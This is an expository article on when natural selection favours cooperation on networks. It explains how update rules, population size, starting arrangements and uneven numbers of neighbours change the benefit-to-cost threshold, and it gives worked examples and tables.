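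Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, generalise this accounting. When help lets someone have more offspring, others must have fewer, so whether selection favours helping depends on how closely those others are related to the helper. If those others live very near the recipient, the helper's relatives lose about as much as they gain. Under death-birth updating, those who lose offspring are two reproductive steps from the recipient, which is far enough away that selection can favour helping neighbours.

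Both approaches give the same threshold for the donation game, but they differ in how far they extend to other games. Allen and colleagues point out that calculating one individual's inclusive-fitness effect requires splitting everyone's fitness into separate contributions from each individual. The donation game allows this because a cooperator adds b to a neighbour's payoff whatever the neighbour does. But if two cooperators produce a bonus that neither could produce alone, the bonus depends on both strategies, and there is no unique way to credit it to one of them. Allen and colleagues conclude that a single individual has no inclusive-fitness effect in general games of this kind, although other researchers have defined versions for pairs or genetic lineages.

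The inclusive-fitness theorists accept much of this. Taylor and colleagues restrict their result to weak, additive effects, and Grafen notes that weak selection does not make the effects additive in every game. The two sides disagree mainly about whether kin selection is the best general account of cooperation on networks. This disagreement does not affect b/c > k as long as payoffs are constant and each act of help has its own separate cost and benefit.

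## Choosing the rule by which strategies are copied

The update rule changes the threshold, unlike the dispute over kin selection. On large regular networks with weak selection, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperation needs a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c greater than the number of neighbours k under death-birth updating, but greater than k + 2 under imitation updating, where people may also keep their own strategy. Under birth-death updating, no ratio is high enough. Allen and Nowak proved that this is also true of pairwise comparison on networks that look the same from every position. All four rules produce the same assortment when selection is weak, so the difference must come from who competes with whom.

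### Four rules on a ring

The difference is easiest to see on a ring, where k = 2. Suppose a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors. Call the last two cooperators C2 and C1, and the first two defectors D1 and D2, so C1 and D1 are neighbours at the boundary.

| | C2 | C1 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating neighbours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |
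| Payoff if b = 3, c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The boundary moves only when C1's strategy replaces D1's or the other way round.

Under death-birth updating, C1 competes with D2, or C2 with D1. In both cases the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b − 2c, which gives the familiar benefit-to-cost threshold of 2.

Under birth-death updating, the boundary moves when C1 or D1 reproduces and its offspring replaces the other. Either offspring has a one in two chance of doing so, so only the payoffs of C1 and D1 matter. C1 receives b from its one cooperating neighbour, and D1 receives b from C1. C1 also bears a cost of 2c, so D1's payoff is 2c higher however large b is. Pairwise comparison gives the same result because it also compares C1 with D1.

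Imitation adds the reconsidering member itself as a third candidate to copy. With b = 3 and c = 1, D1 chooses among C1, itself and D2, whose payoffs average 1.33. C1 earns only 1, so D1 switches to cooperation slightly less than a third of the time. When C1 reconsiders, it chooses among C2, itself and D1, whose payoffs average 2.67. D1 earns 3, so C1 switches to defection slightly more than a third of the time. In general, C1's payoff exceeds the average by (b − 4c)/3 when D1 reconsiders, and D1's payoff falls below the average by the same amount when C1 reconsiders. The row of cooperators therefore tends to grow only if b/c > 4.

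A benefit three times the cost is therefore enough for cooperation to spread on a ring under death-birth updating, but not under the other three rules.

### Why cooperators lose to their direct neighbours

The same reasoning works with more neighbours. Suppose each member of a network has four neighbours, one member in ten cooperates, and a cooperator is next to a defector. The cooperator has an average of 1.2 cooperators among its three other neighbours, and the defector has 0.2 among its own three. But the defector also receives help from the cooperator beside it, so its total is also 1.2. With b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 6. The gap is ck, and a larger b raises both payoffs equally.

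Under death-birth updating, the competing cooperator and defector are two steps apart. On a network without triangles, the defector therefore gets no help from the cooperator, and the cooperator keeps its advantage of one extra cooperating neighbour.

Allen and Nowak's exact condition for birth-death updating and pairwise comparison is that a cooperator must earn more, on average, than a random direct neighbour. If s(n) is again the chance that someone n random steps from a cooperator also cooperates, this means

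b(s(1) − s(2)) > c(1 − s(1)).

The left side is slightly negative because a two-step walk sometimes returns to the cooperator it started from, so a cooperator's neighbours receive slightly more help than the cooperator does. The condition becomes −c(N − 1) − b > 0, which is impossible. Dividing its left side by −(N − 1) gives c + b/(N − 1), the margin by which defectors lead in a fully mixed population. So under these rules the network makes no difference to whether selection favours cooperation. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that birth-death updating never favours cooperation from any starting arrangement, even with more cooperators or with cooperators grouped together.

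Biologists often explain this failure by noting that members compete with the same neighbours they help, so the competition cancels the benefit of helping. Allen and Nowak consider this explanation incomplete, since cooperation also fails under birth-death updating when members help one set of people and replace another. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (2013), Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues attribute the failure to mortality instead. Under birth-death updating, a member with fitter neighbours is more likely to be replaced by their offspring, so cooperators shorten their own lives by helping.

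The names of the rules suggest that the order of birth and death is decisive, but it also matters which of the two events depends on payoffs. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) covers two variants in which payoffs affect survival:

- A random member reproduces, and its offspring is more likely to displace a neighbour with a low payoff. The condition is the same as under ordinary death-birth updating.
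- Members with low payoffs are more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills the place. Selection never favours cooperation.

In the first variant, as in ordinary death-birth updating, a location is picked at random, and a choice is then made among its neighbours based on their payoffs. These neighbours are two steps from one another.

Imitation updating combines both kinds of contest. A cooperator faces each direct neighbour twice, once when it reconsiders its own strategy and once when the neighbour does. It also faces the neighbour's other neighbours in the second case. In Allen and Nowak's condition, the comparisons with direct neighbours and with members two steps away have weights in the ratio 2 to k. Since a cooperator trails a neighbouring defector by ck and leads one two steps away by b − ck, cooperation needs

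2 × (−ck) + k × (b − ck) > 0,

which simplifies to b/c > k + 2. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated imitation on the same five types of network as before, with 100 members, the results agreed well with this threshold.

### How many people to consult

Imitation updating assumes that people look at all their neighbours, and pairwise comparison that they look at only one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, connect the two. In their model, a person who reconsiders sees the payoffs of s randomly chosen neighbours and gives a weight θ to their own payoff, with the rest shared equally among the neighbours. In a large population where everyone consults at least two neighbours, their formula for the threshold simplifies to

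k + (2θ/(1 − θ)) × s(k − 1)/(s − 1).

If people ignore their own payoff (θ = 0), the second term disappears and the threshold is k, whether they consult two neighbours or all of them. Death-birth updating therefore doesn't require anyone to consult all their neighbours. If people do consider their own payoff, the threshold rises steeply as they consult fewer neighbours. Suppose everyone has 36 neighbours and gives their own payoff the same weight as each payoff they look at. The threshold is 38 if they consult all 36 neighbours, 53.5 if they consult five and 106 if they consult two. If they consult only one, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough, whatever positive weight they give their own payoff.

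People may also differ in how many others they consult. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 people with five neighbours each, who consulted three of them on average. When people considered their own payoffs, the threshold was lowest if everybody consulted exactly three. It was higher if a fifth of them consulted one neighbour, a fifth two, and so on up to five, because consulting few neighbours harms cooperation more than consulting many helps it.

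When people interact in groups, it also matters whether they consult peers from one group or several. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, study a game in which members contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and split equally. If everyone consults peers from just one of their groups, selection favours contributing only when the multiplier exceeds the group size, so that contributors get back more than they put in. For people who each belong to four groups of five, the multiplier must exceed 5, but consulting one peer from each of two groups lowers this threshold to about 3.8. Peers in the same group benefit from each other's contributions, much as a defector benefits from a neighbouring cooperator.

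### Judging people by how their neighbours do

So far only a candidate's own payoff has determined how likely others are to copy it. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) keep death-birth updating but base a candidate's fitness on its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of its neighbours. They call a positive λ assimilative comparison and a negative λ contrastive comparison, which they associate with envy and resentment.

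Under "social comparison", a positive λ gives candidates credit for having prosperous neighbours, which favours cooperators because they make their neighbours prosperous. A negative λ penalises cooperators for the same reason. The term does not mean that people compare themselves with those they copy, since the member whose strategy is replaced still has no influence on the choice.

On a large regular network without triangles, the paper's general formula reduces to

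(b/c)* = (k + λ)/(1 + λ), for λ > −1.

With four neighbours, the threshold is 4 at λ = 0, as expected. It falls to 3 at λ = 0.5 and rises to 7 at λ = −0.5. Xiong and colleagues found effects in the same direction in simulations on random regular, small-world and scale-free networks. At λ = −1 or below, no ratio above 1 is enough. The paper describes a range of λ in which cooperation is favoured when b/c is *below* a critical value, but on this kind of network that value is less than 1, so this result does not apply to help whose benefit exceeds its cost.

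Two of the paper's other results need more caution. Xiong and colleagues report that social comparison has less effect in highly connected networks. The formula doesn't imply this for the threshold in a large population, since λ = 0.5 still lowers it from 36 to about 24 when individuals have 36 neighbours. They also used an optimisation algorithm to give each individual a different λ, and pushed the threshold below 0.5 on all seven networks they tried. With a threshold that low, helping could spread even if it cost the donor more than twice what the recipient gained. The algorithm left most individuals only weakly assimilative but gave a minority extreme values of λ, which raised the average to between about 31 and 237, depending on the network. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has calibrated λ on behavioural data. The results for moderate values show that the threshold can fall below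 k if people admire those whose neighbours do well, but not how far it falls in any real population.

### When people help some and copy others

People don't necessarily copy the same people they help. Someone might help close friends but pick up habits from everyone at school. Allen and Nowak therefore use two networks, one for interaction and one for copying, and require both to look the same from every member's place. Under death-birth updating in a large population, selection favours cooperation when b × r > c. Here r is the chance that a random step along a copying tie, followed by a random step along an interaction tie, leads back to the start. If everyone helps h people and copies from g people, and l people belong to both groups, r is l/(gh) and the condition becomes

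b/c > gh/l.

A cooperator benefits from being imitated only if the imitator then helps it in return. If no tie is used for both copying and helping, cooperation therefore cannot spread at any benefit-to-cost ratio.

The table is for a large, regular population in which each person has 36 contacts, 6 of whom are friends. These numbers are the averages from the French high school.

| Whom people help | Whom they copy | Threshold, death-birth | Threshold, imitation |
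|---|---|---|---|
| 6 friends | 6 friends | 6 | 8 |
| 6 friends | 36 contacts | 36 | 38 |
| 36 contacts | 6 friends | 36 | 48 |
| 36 contacts | 36 contacts | 36 | 38 |

Helping only one's friends lowers the benefit-to-cost threshold only if people also copy only their friends. Anyone who uses the smaller friendship network to argue that cooperation can spread therefore has to show that both help and imitation stay within it. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, separating the network for helping from the network for copying doesn't enable cooperation to spread.

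### Is the rule an artefact of death-birth updating?

Since such small changes to the model can remove the threshold altogether, b/c > k may be an artefact of one update rule. Modellers assume a strict sequence of one death and then one birth for convenience, but real populations do not follow it. Zukewich and colleagues argue that the effect of population structure "should not hinge on a simplifying assumption".

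They respond with a model that mixes the two. Each step is a death-birth event with probability α and a birth-death event otherwise. The cooperator's average lead is b − ck in the first kind of event and −ck in the second, so the mixture gives a lead of αb − ck. Cooperation is favoured when

b/c > k/α.

Cooperation is thus favoured at some benefit-to-cost ratio as long as any share of the updates is death-birth. Only pure birth-death updating rules this out, and Zukewich and colleagues conclude that pure birth-death updating is the fragile special case. Their simulations on a square lattice agreed well with the calculation.

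This is a good reply to the claim that cooperation depends on one exact sequence of events, but it does not show that k is the threshold. With four neighbours, the threshold is 8 if half the events are death-birth and 40 if a tenth are. The reply also does not address pairwise comparison. In the model of Wang and colleagues, cooperation fails whenever everyone consults a single neighbour and gives any weight to their own payoff, which covers a range of behaviour rather than one extreme case.

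The share of death-birth events, α, may have an ecological meaning. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model in which members die at one rate, leaving a vacancy for their neighbours, and give birth at another, displacing a neighbour. In that model, α is the death rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the rates are equal, α is ½ and the threshold is 2k. But Brewster and colleagues consider it speculative and difficult to estimate α for a real population. Doing so would require measured fixation probabilities or times on a known network, and even these might fit more than one value of α.

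### Matching the rule to a population

The first question in choosing a rule is what disappears when a strategy spreads. If an organism disappears, the next question is whether deaths make room for births or births cause deaths. Death-birth updating is a reasonable description of a forest where a tree falls and the seedlings of nearby trees compete for the gap. Birth-death updating is closer when dividing cells push their neighbours out of a crowded tissue, provided that help makes cells divide faster. If help instead makes cells harder to push out, the benefit-to-cost threshold is again k.

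If people only switch habits, the choice of rule depends on whose payoffs they can see and whether they compare these with their own. A newcomer to a workplace who looks at how several colleagues are doing has no results of their own to consider, so the threshold is k. An established employee who compares their own results with those of one colleague at a time follows pairwise comparison. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually update, but the table shows how much the rule affects whether cooperation can spread in a large regular population where people help and copy the same neighbours.

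| What happens | Threshold | With 4 neighbours | With 36 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours compete for a random vacancy, or people copy others without regard to their own payoff | k | 4 | 36 |
| People weigh their own payoff equally with those of all neighbours | k + 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Half of events are death-birth and half birth-death | 2k | 8 | 72 |
| People weigh their own payoff equally with those of two neighbours | 3k − 2 | 10 | 106 |
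| People compare themselves with one neighbour | none | none | none |
| Successful members reproduce and displace a random neighbour | none | none | none |

Every threshold in the table is at least k. If b/c is less than k, selection therefore does not favour cooperation under any of these rules, unless people also give others credit for how well their neighbours do. If b/c is greater than k, whether selection favours cooperation depends on the rule, so we need to know whether people compare themselves with one neighbour or several.

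## Correcting the threshold for population size

Even under death-birth updating, the threshold is k only when the population is very large. On a regular network of N members with k neighbours each, the exact result for weak selection is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

where (b/c)*, the critical ratio, is the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation. Taylor and colleagues derived this in 2007, in the equivalent form k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), for networks on which any two members could swap places. Chen proved that the symmetry is unnecessary. The formula holds on every connected regular network, for any number of cooperators placed at random. Allen and colleagues extended it to ties of unequal strength by replacing k with an effective number of neighbours, which is smaller when a few strong ties dominate.

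The formula depends only on N and k, so two regular networks of the same size and degree have the same threshold, no matter how their ties are arranged.

### Where the two subtractions come from

The formula follows from the earlier condition for death-birth updating,

b(s(1) − s(3)) > c(1 − s(2)),

where s(n) is again the chance that someone n random steps from a cooperator also cooperates. The large-population argument assumed that s stays the same over any step that doesn't begin at the walk's starting point. In a finite population it rises very slightly. Allen and Nowak show that when mutation is rare, the fall in s over each step is proportional to

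N × (the chance that the walk is at its starting point) − 1.

The −1 is needed because s cannot keep falling for ever. A long walk is back at its starting point on about one step in N, so small rises on all the other steps have to balance the large falls on those.

The first step begins at the starting point, so s falls by N − 1 units. The second step never begins there, so s rises by 1 unit. The third begins there with probability 1/k, so s falls by N/k − 1 units. The sum of the first two changes makes 1 − s(2) equal to N − 2 units, and the sum of the last two makes s(1) − s(3) equal to N/k − 2 units, which gives the formula. Both differences include the −2 because the competitors are two steps apart.

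The subtractions account for two effects of a small population. A cooperator's rivals are slightly more likely to be cooperators themselves, which reduces the disadvantage of bearing the cost. They are also slightly more likely to have cooperating neighbours, which reduces the advantage a cooperator gets from receiving help. Each effect subtracts 2 units, but the disadvantage starts at N units and the advantage at only N/k. The advantage therefore shrinks by a much larger proportion, and the threshold rises.

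Taylor and colleagues give the example of two rings of five, in which each member also has one tie to the other ring. Here N = 10 and k = 3, so the cost side is 8 units and the benefit side is 1⅓. The threshold is therefore 6, twice the number of neighbours. For two rings of 18, the threshold is 3.4. They also simulated networks of 6 to 20 members with three neighbours each, running every combination of population size and benefit 10,000 times. The predicted threshold falls from infinity at N = 6 to about 3.9 at N = 20. The results matched this prediction even though selection was not especially weak, with cooperation costing a tenth of baseline fitness.

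### How large the correction is

The table gives the exact threshold for three population sizes. The middle one, 327, is the number of students in the French high-school study.

| Neighbours, k | N = 100 | N = 327 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 36 | 126 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| 49 | 2,401 | 69.5 | 54.2 |
| 50 | infinite | 71.6 | 55.4 |
| 99 | −99 | 249 | 123 |

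The correction hardly matters with four neighbours, but with 36 neighbours in a population of 100, the simple rule's threshold is too low by a factor of 3.5. If every student in the French school had exactly 36 contacts, help would have to be worth about 46 times its cost for cooperation to spread, rather than the 36 times given by the simple rule.

Unless the population is very small, the threshold is roughly k/(1 − 2k/N), so the error in the rule b/c > k depends on k/N, the share of the population that each member has as neighbours. If each member is connected to a quarter of the others, the threshold is about 2k. For the threshold to be within 10 per cent of k, the population must have nearly 70 members when k = 4 and more than 770 when k = 36. For large k, the required population is about 22 times k. The rule is therefore reliable only when k is far below N.

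Near the threshold, the simple rule can give the wrong direction of selection. In a population of 100 with ten neighbours each, b = 11, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, the large-population formula gives a lone cooperator a 0.0105 chance of taking over, above the neutral 0.01. Chen's exact first-order formula gives 0.0095, below it. The same error explains at least part of the poor fit that Ohtsuki and colleagues found in their simulations with ten neighbours. The corrected threshold on a regular network is 12.25 for their populations of 100 and 10.4 for those of 500.

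The threshold marks where the effect of selection changes sign, but it doesn't measure how strong that effect is. McAvoy and Allen compare two irregular networks of 50 members at b = 10 and c = 1, and find that selection improves a rare cooperator's chances more on the network with the higher threshold.

Imitation updating needs a similar correction. In a population of 100 with ten neighbours each, Chen's result gives a threshold of 15.1, compared with 12 under the large-population rule. With 36 neighbours each, it gives 143, compared with 38. The threshold becomes infinite at 49 neighbours, one fewer than under death-birth updating.

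### When everyone is tied to half the population

When k = N/2, the factor multiplying the benefit, N/k − 2, is zero. A cooperator then receives no more help, on average, than its rivals, so the only difference between them is the cost the cooperator bears.

Suppose, for example, that a network consists of two teams of 50, and everyone has ties to all members of the other team but to nobody in their own. When someone in the first team dies, the 50 members of the second team compete for the place. They all have the whole first team as neighbours, so they all receive the same help. But the cooperators among them also bear the cost of helping, so they do worse than the defectors however large b is. Allen and colleagues prove that cooperation cannot be favoured on any network of this kind, even when the teams differ in size.

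### Negative thresholds and spite

When each individual has more than N/2 neighbours, the benefit term is negative because a cooperator's rivals receive more help than the cooperator does. Increasing b then strengthens selection against cooperation, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour it.

The condition b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2) can still hold if b is negative, meaning that a member incurs a cost c to harm each neighbour. Biologists call this spite. If the harm to each neighbour is h, selection favours spite when h/c exceeds the absolute value of the threshold. In a population of 100, the harm must be more than 2,499 times the cost when everyone has 51 neighbours, 147 times with 75 neighbours and 99 times with 99 neighbours.

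The last of these is the complete network, or fully mixed population. Substituting k = N − 1 into the formula gives

(b/c)* = −(N − 1).

This agrees with the direct calculation, in which defectors lead by c + b/(N − 1). Replacing b with −h changes the lead to c − h/(N − 1), which is negative when h > (N − 1)c. In a team of ten, a spiteful member spends 9c on harming its nine colleagues, and each of them loses h, so it comes out ahead of them if h > 9c. It is worse off than before, but because the number of places is fixed, it only needs to do less badly than its rivals.

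In a fully mixed population of 1,000, the harm would have to be 999 times the cost. Spite is therefore possible mainly in small groups. *Social evolution in structured populations* (Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli, 2014) reaches this conclusion for a wide class of symmetric networks.

The update rule also matters for spite. Under birth-death updating, the condition −c(N − 1) − b > 0 makes −(N − 1) the threshold on every regular network, including sparse ones. The same threshold holds under death-birth updating if payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction, because Débarre and colleagues show that the two cases are equivalent on their networks. In both, a member competes with its direct neighbours, so harming them removes its rivals.

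### What the starting arrangement changes

All these thresholds apply when the population starts with one cooperator, or with several placed at random. Starting with more randomly placed cooperators makes them more likely to take over, but it doesn't change the threshold that determines whether selection helps or hinders them.

Someone who wants to promote cooperation might choose the places deliberately. Chen and colleagues found the threshold for any starting arrangement on a regular network under death-birth updating. It depends on three quantities:

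- p, the share of members who cooperate;
- y, the chance that a random step from a random member leads from a cooperator to a defector;
- z, the chance that two independent picks from a random member's neighbours produce first a cooperator and then a defector.

The threshold is

(b/c)* = k × (Np(1 − p) − y)/(Np(1 − p) − k(y + z)),

provided that the denominator is positive. Otherwise no benefit is large enough.

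In a large population, y and z are negligible beside Np(1 − p), so the threshold is close to k for every arrangement and every number of cooperators. Chen and colleagues also show that the threshold differs from k by at most 0.4 when each member has four neighbours and the population has 10,000 members. The guarantee is much weaker for well-connected populations. With 36 neighbours, a population needs a million members to guarantee a difference of at most 3, although the actual difference may be far smaller.

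In small populations the places matter. On a ring of ten, where everyone has two neighbours, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Cooperators at the start | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One, or any number in random places | 2.67 |
| Two side by side | 2.50 |
| Five in a row | 2.29 |
| Five, alternating with defectors | 2.67 |
| Three, with at least two defectors between any two of them | 3.00 |

Cooperators who start side by side help each other from the beginning and have fewer ties to defectors. If b/c is 2.4, selection favours the row of five but works against a single cooperator. Three scattered cooperators need a higher ratio than one does, so adding cooperators in scattered positions can turn selection against them.

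The effect can be much larger than this. Chen and colleagues describe a network of nine members with four neighbours each, on which selection favours a single cooperator only when b/c exceeds 28. Selection does not favour one particular arrangement of several cooperators on that network, however high the ratio. They also describe another small network on which selection never favours a single cooperator but does favour a certain group of them when b/c exceeds 42.

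Checking a given arrangement of cooperators takes little computation, even on a large network, but finding the best one is hard because there are many possibilities. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a fast method for finding it exists. More cooperators are not always better, even when they are well placed. On a network of 12 members with three neighbours each, Chen and colleagues identified the arrangement with the lowest threshold, and adding more cooperators to it raised the threshold.

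When everyone is tied to less than half the population, starting with two neighbouring cooperators always gives a lower threshold than starting with one cooperator or with two in random places. The reduction can be small. With 100 members and 36 neighbours each, the threshold falls from 126 to between about 121 and 125, depending on how many neighbours the two cooperators share.

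## Calculating the threshold when people have different numbers of neighbours

The thresholds so far apply to networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Social networks are rarely like that, and using the average number of neighbours in the same formulas can give the wrong threshold. Allen and colleagues found an exact method that works on any connected network under death-birth updating and weak selection. It requires only a list of who is tied to whom.

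### Tracing strategies back to a common source

Under death-birth updating, each member got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Without selection, every neighbour is equally likely to be the source, so tracing a strategy back in time is a random walk on the network. The walks of two members meet at a common ancestor, and the expected time until they meet is the two members' coalescence time. Allen and colleagues prove that this also equals the expected total time the two spend with different strategies, from the arrival of a single newcomer until one strategy has taken over.

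The threshold then takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each pair of members, write down pij, the chance that a random step from i leads to j. This is 1 divided by i's number of neighbours if the two are neighbours, and 0 otherwise.
2. Find the coalescence times τij. A member's coalescence time with itself is 0. For two different members, τij = 1 + ½ Σ pik τkj + ½ Σ pjk τik, where both sums run over all members k.
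3. Pick a starting member with a chance proportional to its number of neighbours, take n random steps, and average the coalescence time between the two ends of the walk. Do this for walks of one, two and three steps to get t1, t2 and t3.
4. Calculate (b/c)* = t2/(t3 − t1).

In the second step, one of the two walkers, picked at random, moves to a random neighbour. The 1 in the equation accounts for this move, and the sums average over the neighbours the walker might move to. There is one equation for each pair of members, so there would be 53,301 equations for the 327 students of the French high school.

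The third step gives more weight to well-connected members because neighbours copy them more often. Without selection, a newcomer's chance of taking over is proportional to its number of neighbours. Li, Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of random and scale-free networks (*Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, 2013).

As on regular networks, the formula compares a cooperator with a rival two steps away, but it uses times instead of probabilities. The cooperator bears the cost c for t2 longer than its rival, because their strategies differ for that long. It also receives help for t3 − t1 longer, because its neighbours are one step away from it and the rival's are three. With payoffs averaged over neighbours, the cooperator does better if b(t3 − t1) > c × t2. The threshold is infinite if t3 = t1 and negative if t3 < t1.

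The result is exact only in the limit of weak selection. To test its accuracy beyond that limit, Allen and colleagues ran 500,000 simulations for each combination of network and benefit, with cooperation costing 2.5 per cent of baseline fitness. The calculated thresholds were still highly accurate.

### Four people in a line

Suppose four people, numbered 1 to 4, stand in a line and each is tied only to those next to them. The two at the ends have one neighbour each and the two in the middle have two, so the mean degree is 1.5.

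Start with walkers at 1 and 2. Half the time the walker at 1 moves, and it can only go to 2, where the walkers meet. Otherwise the walker at 2 moves, either to 1, where they also meet, or to 3. The walkers therefore end up at 1 and 3 a quarter of the time. The same reasoning for the other pairs gives

τ12 = 1 + ¼τ13

τ23 = 1 + ½τ13

τ14 = 1 + τ13

τ13 = 1 + ½τ23 + ¼τ12 + ¼τ14.

The line looks the same from both ends, so these four equations cover all six pairs. Substituting the first three into the last gives τ13 = 2 + (9/16)τ13, so τ13 is 32/7. The other values are 15/7 for an end person and their neighbour, 23/7 for the middle pair and 39/7 for the two ends.

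The next step is to average these times over walks of each length:

- A one-step walk joins an end person and their neighbour two times in three, and the middle pair otherwise. So t1 = ⅔ × 15/7 + ⅓ × 23/7 = 53/21.
- A two-step walk returns to its starting point two times in three, and otherwise ends two places away. So t2 = ⅓ × 32/7 = 32/21.
- A three-step walk joins an end person and their neighbour with probability ½, the middle pair with probability 5/12 and the two ends with probability 1/12. So t3 = ½ × 15/7 + 5/12 × 23/7 + 1/12 × 39/7 = 61/21.

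The threshold is 32/21 divided by 8/21, which is 4. For cooperation to spread, the benefit of helping must be more than four times its cost, even though nobody has more than two neighbours.

Much of the gap between 1.5 and 4 is due to the small population. If we put N = 4 and k = 1.5 into the formula for regular networks, we get 3. The remaining gap, from 3 to 4, is due to the uneven numbers of neighbours.

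The same quantities give the chance that a single cooperator takes over. Allen and colleagues' general expression for this chance is 1/N + δ(b(t3 − t1) − c × t2)/(2N). For this line, it becomes ¼ + δ(b − 4c)/21. With δ = 0.01 and c = 1, the chance is about 0.2505 when b = 5 and 0.2495 when b = 3.

### Why the mean number of neighbours is not enough

Allen and colleagues also rewrite the threshold in a form that shows which features of a network matter. Let two walkers start together at member i and then move separately, and let ri be the expected time until they meet again. Let hi be the chance that a two-step walk from i returns to i, and πi be i's share of all tie ends, which is its number of neighbours divided by the total for all members. Then

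(b/c)* = (Σ πi ri − 2)/(Σ πi ri hi − 2).

On a regular network, the average of ri is N and every hi is 1/k, which gives the familiar formula. On a large network where no member has too large a share of the ties, both sums are much larger than 2, so the threshold is roughly 1 divided by a weighted average of the return chances hi.

A random walk from i returns in two steps if it moves to a neighbour and then back to i. The chance of this, h_i, is the average, over i's neighbours, of 1 divided by their number of neighbours. It is high when i's neighbours have few other ties. This favours cooperation, because more of a cooperator's help then goes to people who help them in return.

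If the remeeting times ri were the same for everyone, the weighted average of hi would be exactly 1 divided by the mean degree. The threshold on a large network would then be the mean degree, the value Li and colleagues obtained from an approximation. But remeeting times differ between members in a way that depends on the whole network.

### The survey of random networks

Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks, most with 100 to 150 members. They used ten standard models, including those for purely random, small-world and scale-free networks and for networks of loosely connected islands. The threshold was positive for 71 per cent of the networks. On the rest, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Every positive threshold was greater than the network's mean number of neighbours.

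The 71 per cent figure depends on the models and settings the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how many real networks can support cooperation. The trend is more informative. The threshold tends to rise with the mean degree until no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough, but networks with the same mean degree often had very different thresholds.

Allen and colleagues also examined every connected network with up to seven members, counting networks with the same pattern of ties only once.

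| Members | Connected networks | Positive threshold | Infinite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 3 | 450 |

Among networks with four members, only the line can support cooperation. On more than half of the networks with seven members, cooperation is never favoured. Here too, every positive threshold exceeded the mean degree.

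This makes the mean degree a useful first check. If b/c is below it, cooperation is very unlikely to be favoured. But it is not a strict lower limit, since Allen and colleagues found an exception in networks of many stars whose hubs are all connected to each other. With enough leaves and stars, the threshold approaches 1.5 while the mean degree is 2. The only lower limit they prove for all networks is that a positive threshold is greater than 1, so the benefit of helping must exceed its cost.

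### The shortcut that uses a neighbour's degree

In 2011 Tomohiko Konno proposed replacing k with the mean degree of a neighbour, which is the average number of neighbours that a randomly chosen neighbour of a randomly chosen member has. On uneven networks it is usually higher than the mean degree, because well-connected people are neighbours of many others.

The shortcut makes sense because the return chances also depend on how many neighbours a person's neighbours have. Allen and colleagues found it reasonable for many of their random networks, but the exact threshold varied considerably among networks for which the shortcut gave the same value. The table compares the shortcut with the exact result on some very small networks. The last four each have six members and five ties, so they have the same mean degree.

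| Network | Mean degree | Mean degree of a neighbour | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people in a line | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4 |
| One person with chains of 1, 2 and 2 people attached | 1.67 | 2.11 | 3.02 |
| One person with chains of 1, 1 and 3 people attached | 1.67 | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| Two neighbours with two more neighbours each | 1.67 | 2.56 | 3.32 |
| One person tied to five others | 1.67 | 4.33 | none |

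Among the networks of six, the shortcut ranks the thresholds correctly, which the mean degree cannot do. But its values are well below the exact ones, partly because it leaves out population size. It also gives a finite value for the last network, where no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough. The line of four has the lowest value on the shortcut but the highest finite threshold, so the shortcut can give the wrong ranking when populations differ in size.

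The two networks with three chains also show that no formula based only on the number of neighbours can be exact. In both, one person has three neighbours, two people have two and three people have one, yet the networks' thresholds differ slightly, by about 3 per cent.

### Thresholds for real networks

The shortcut matters less for networks of a few thousand people, since computers can solve the full equations. Allen and colleagues solved them for three human networks. The Framingham network consists of relatives, friends and co-workers recorded in 1971 for a long-running US heart study. The second comes from Facebook. In the third, two physicists are neighbours if they have written a paper together. The fourth column gives the threshold for a regular network with the same size and mean degree.

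| Network | Members | Mean degree | If everyone had the mean number | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 5,253 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 43.7 | 44.6 | 48.5 |
| Co-authors in physics | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The Framingham and co-author networks have the same mean degree, but the threshold is about a fifth higher in Framingham. On all three networks, the mean degree is closer to the exact threshold than it is on the tiny networks above. In Framingham, the exact calculation is needed if b/c is estimated at 7, but not if it is known to be 3 or 20.

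The uncertainty about which ties to count can be much larger than this. Allen and colleagues also studied social networks of dolphins, macaques, Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. If every pair of zebras or wild asses ever seen together counts as a tie, the networks are so dense that they behave like fully mixed populations. If most of the weight goes to pairs that associate more often than chance would predict, the networks can promote cooperation. Allen and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a threshold for a specific behaviour, based on what the ties mean for that behaviour. For example, seeing two zebras in the same herd is weak evidence that they help each other.

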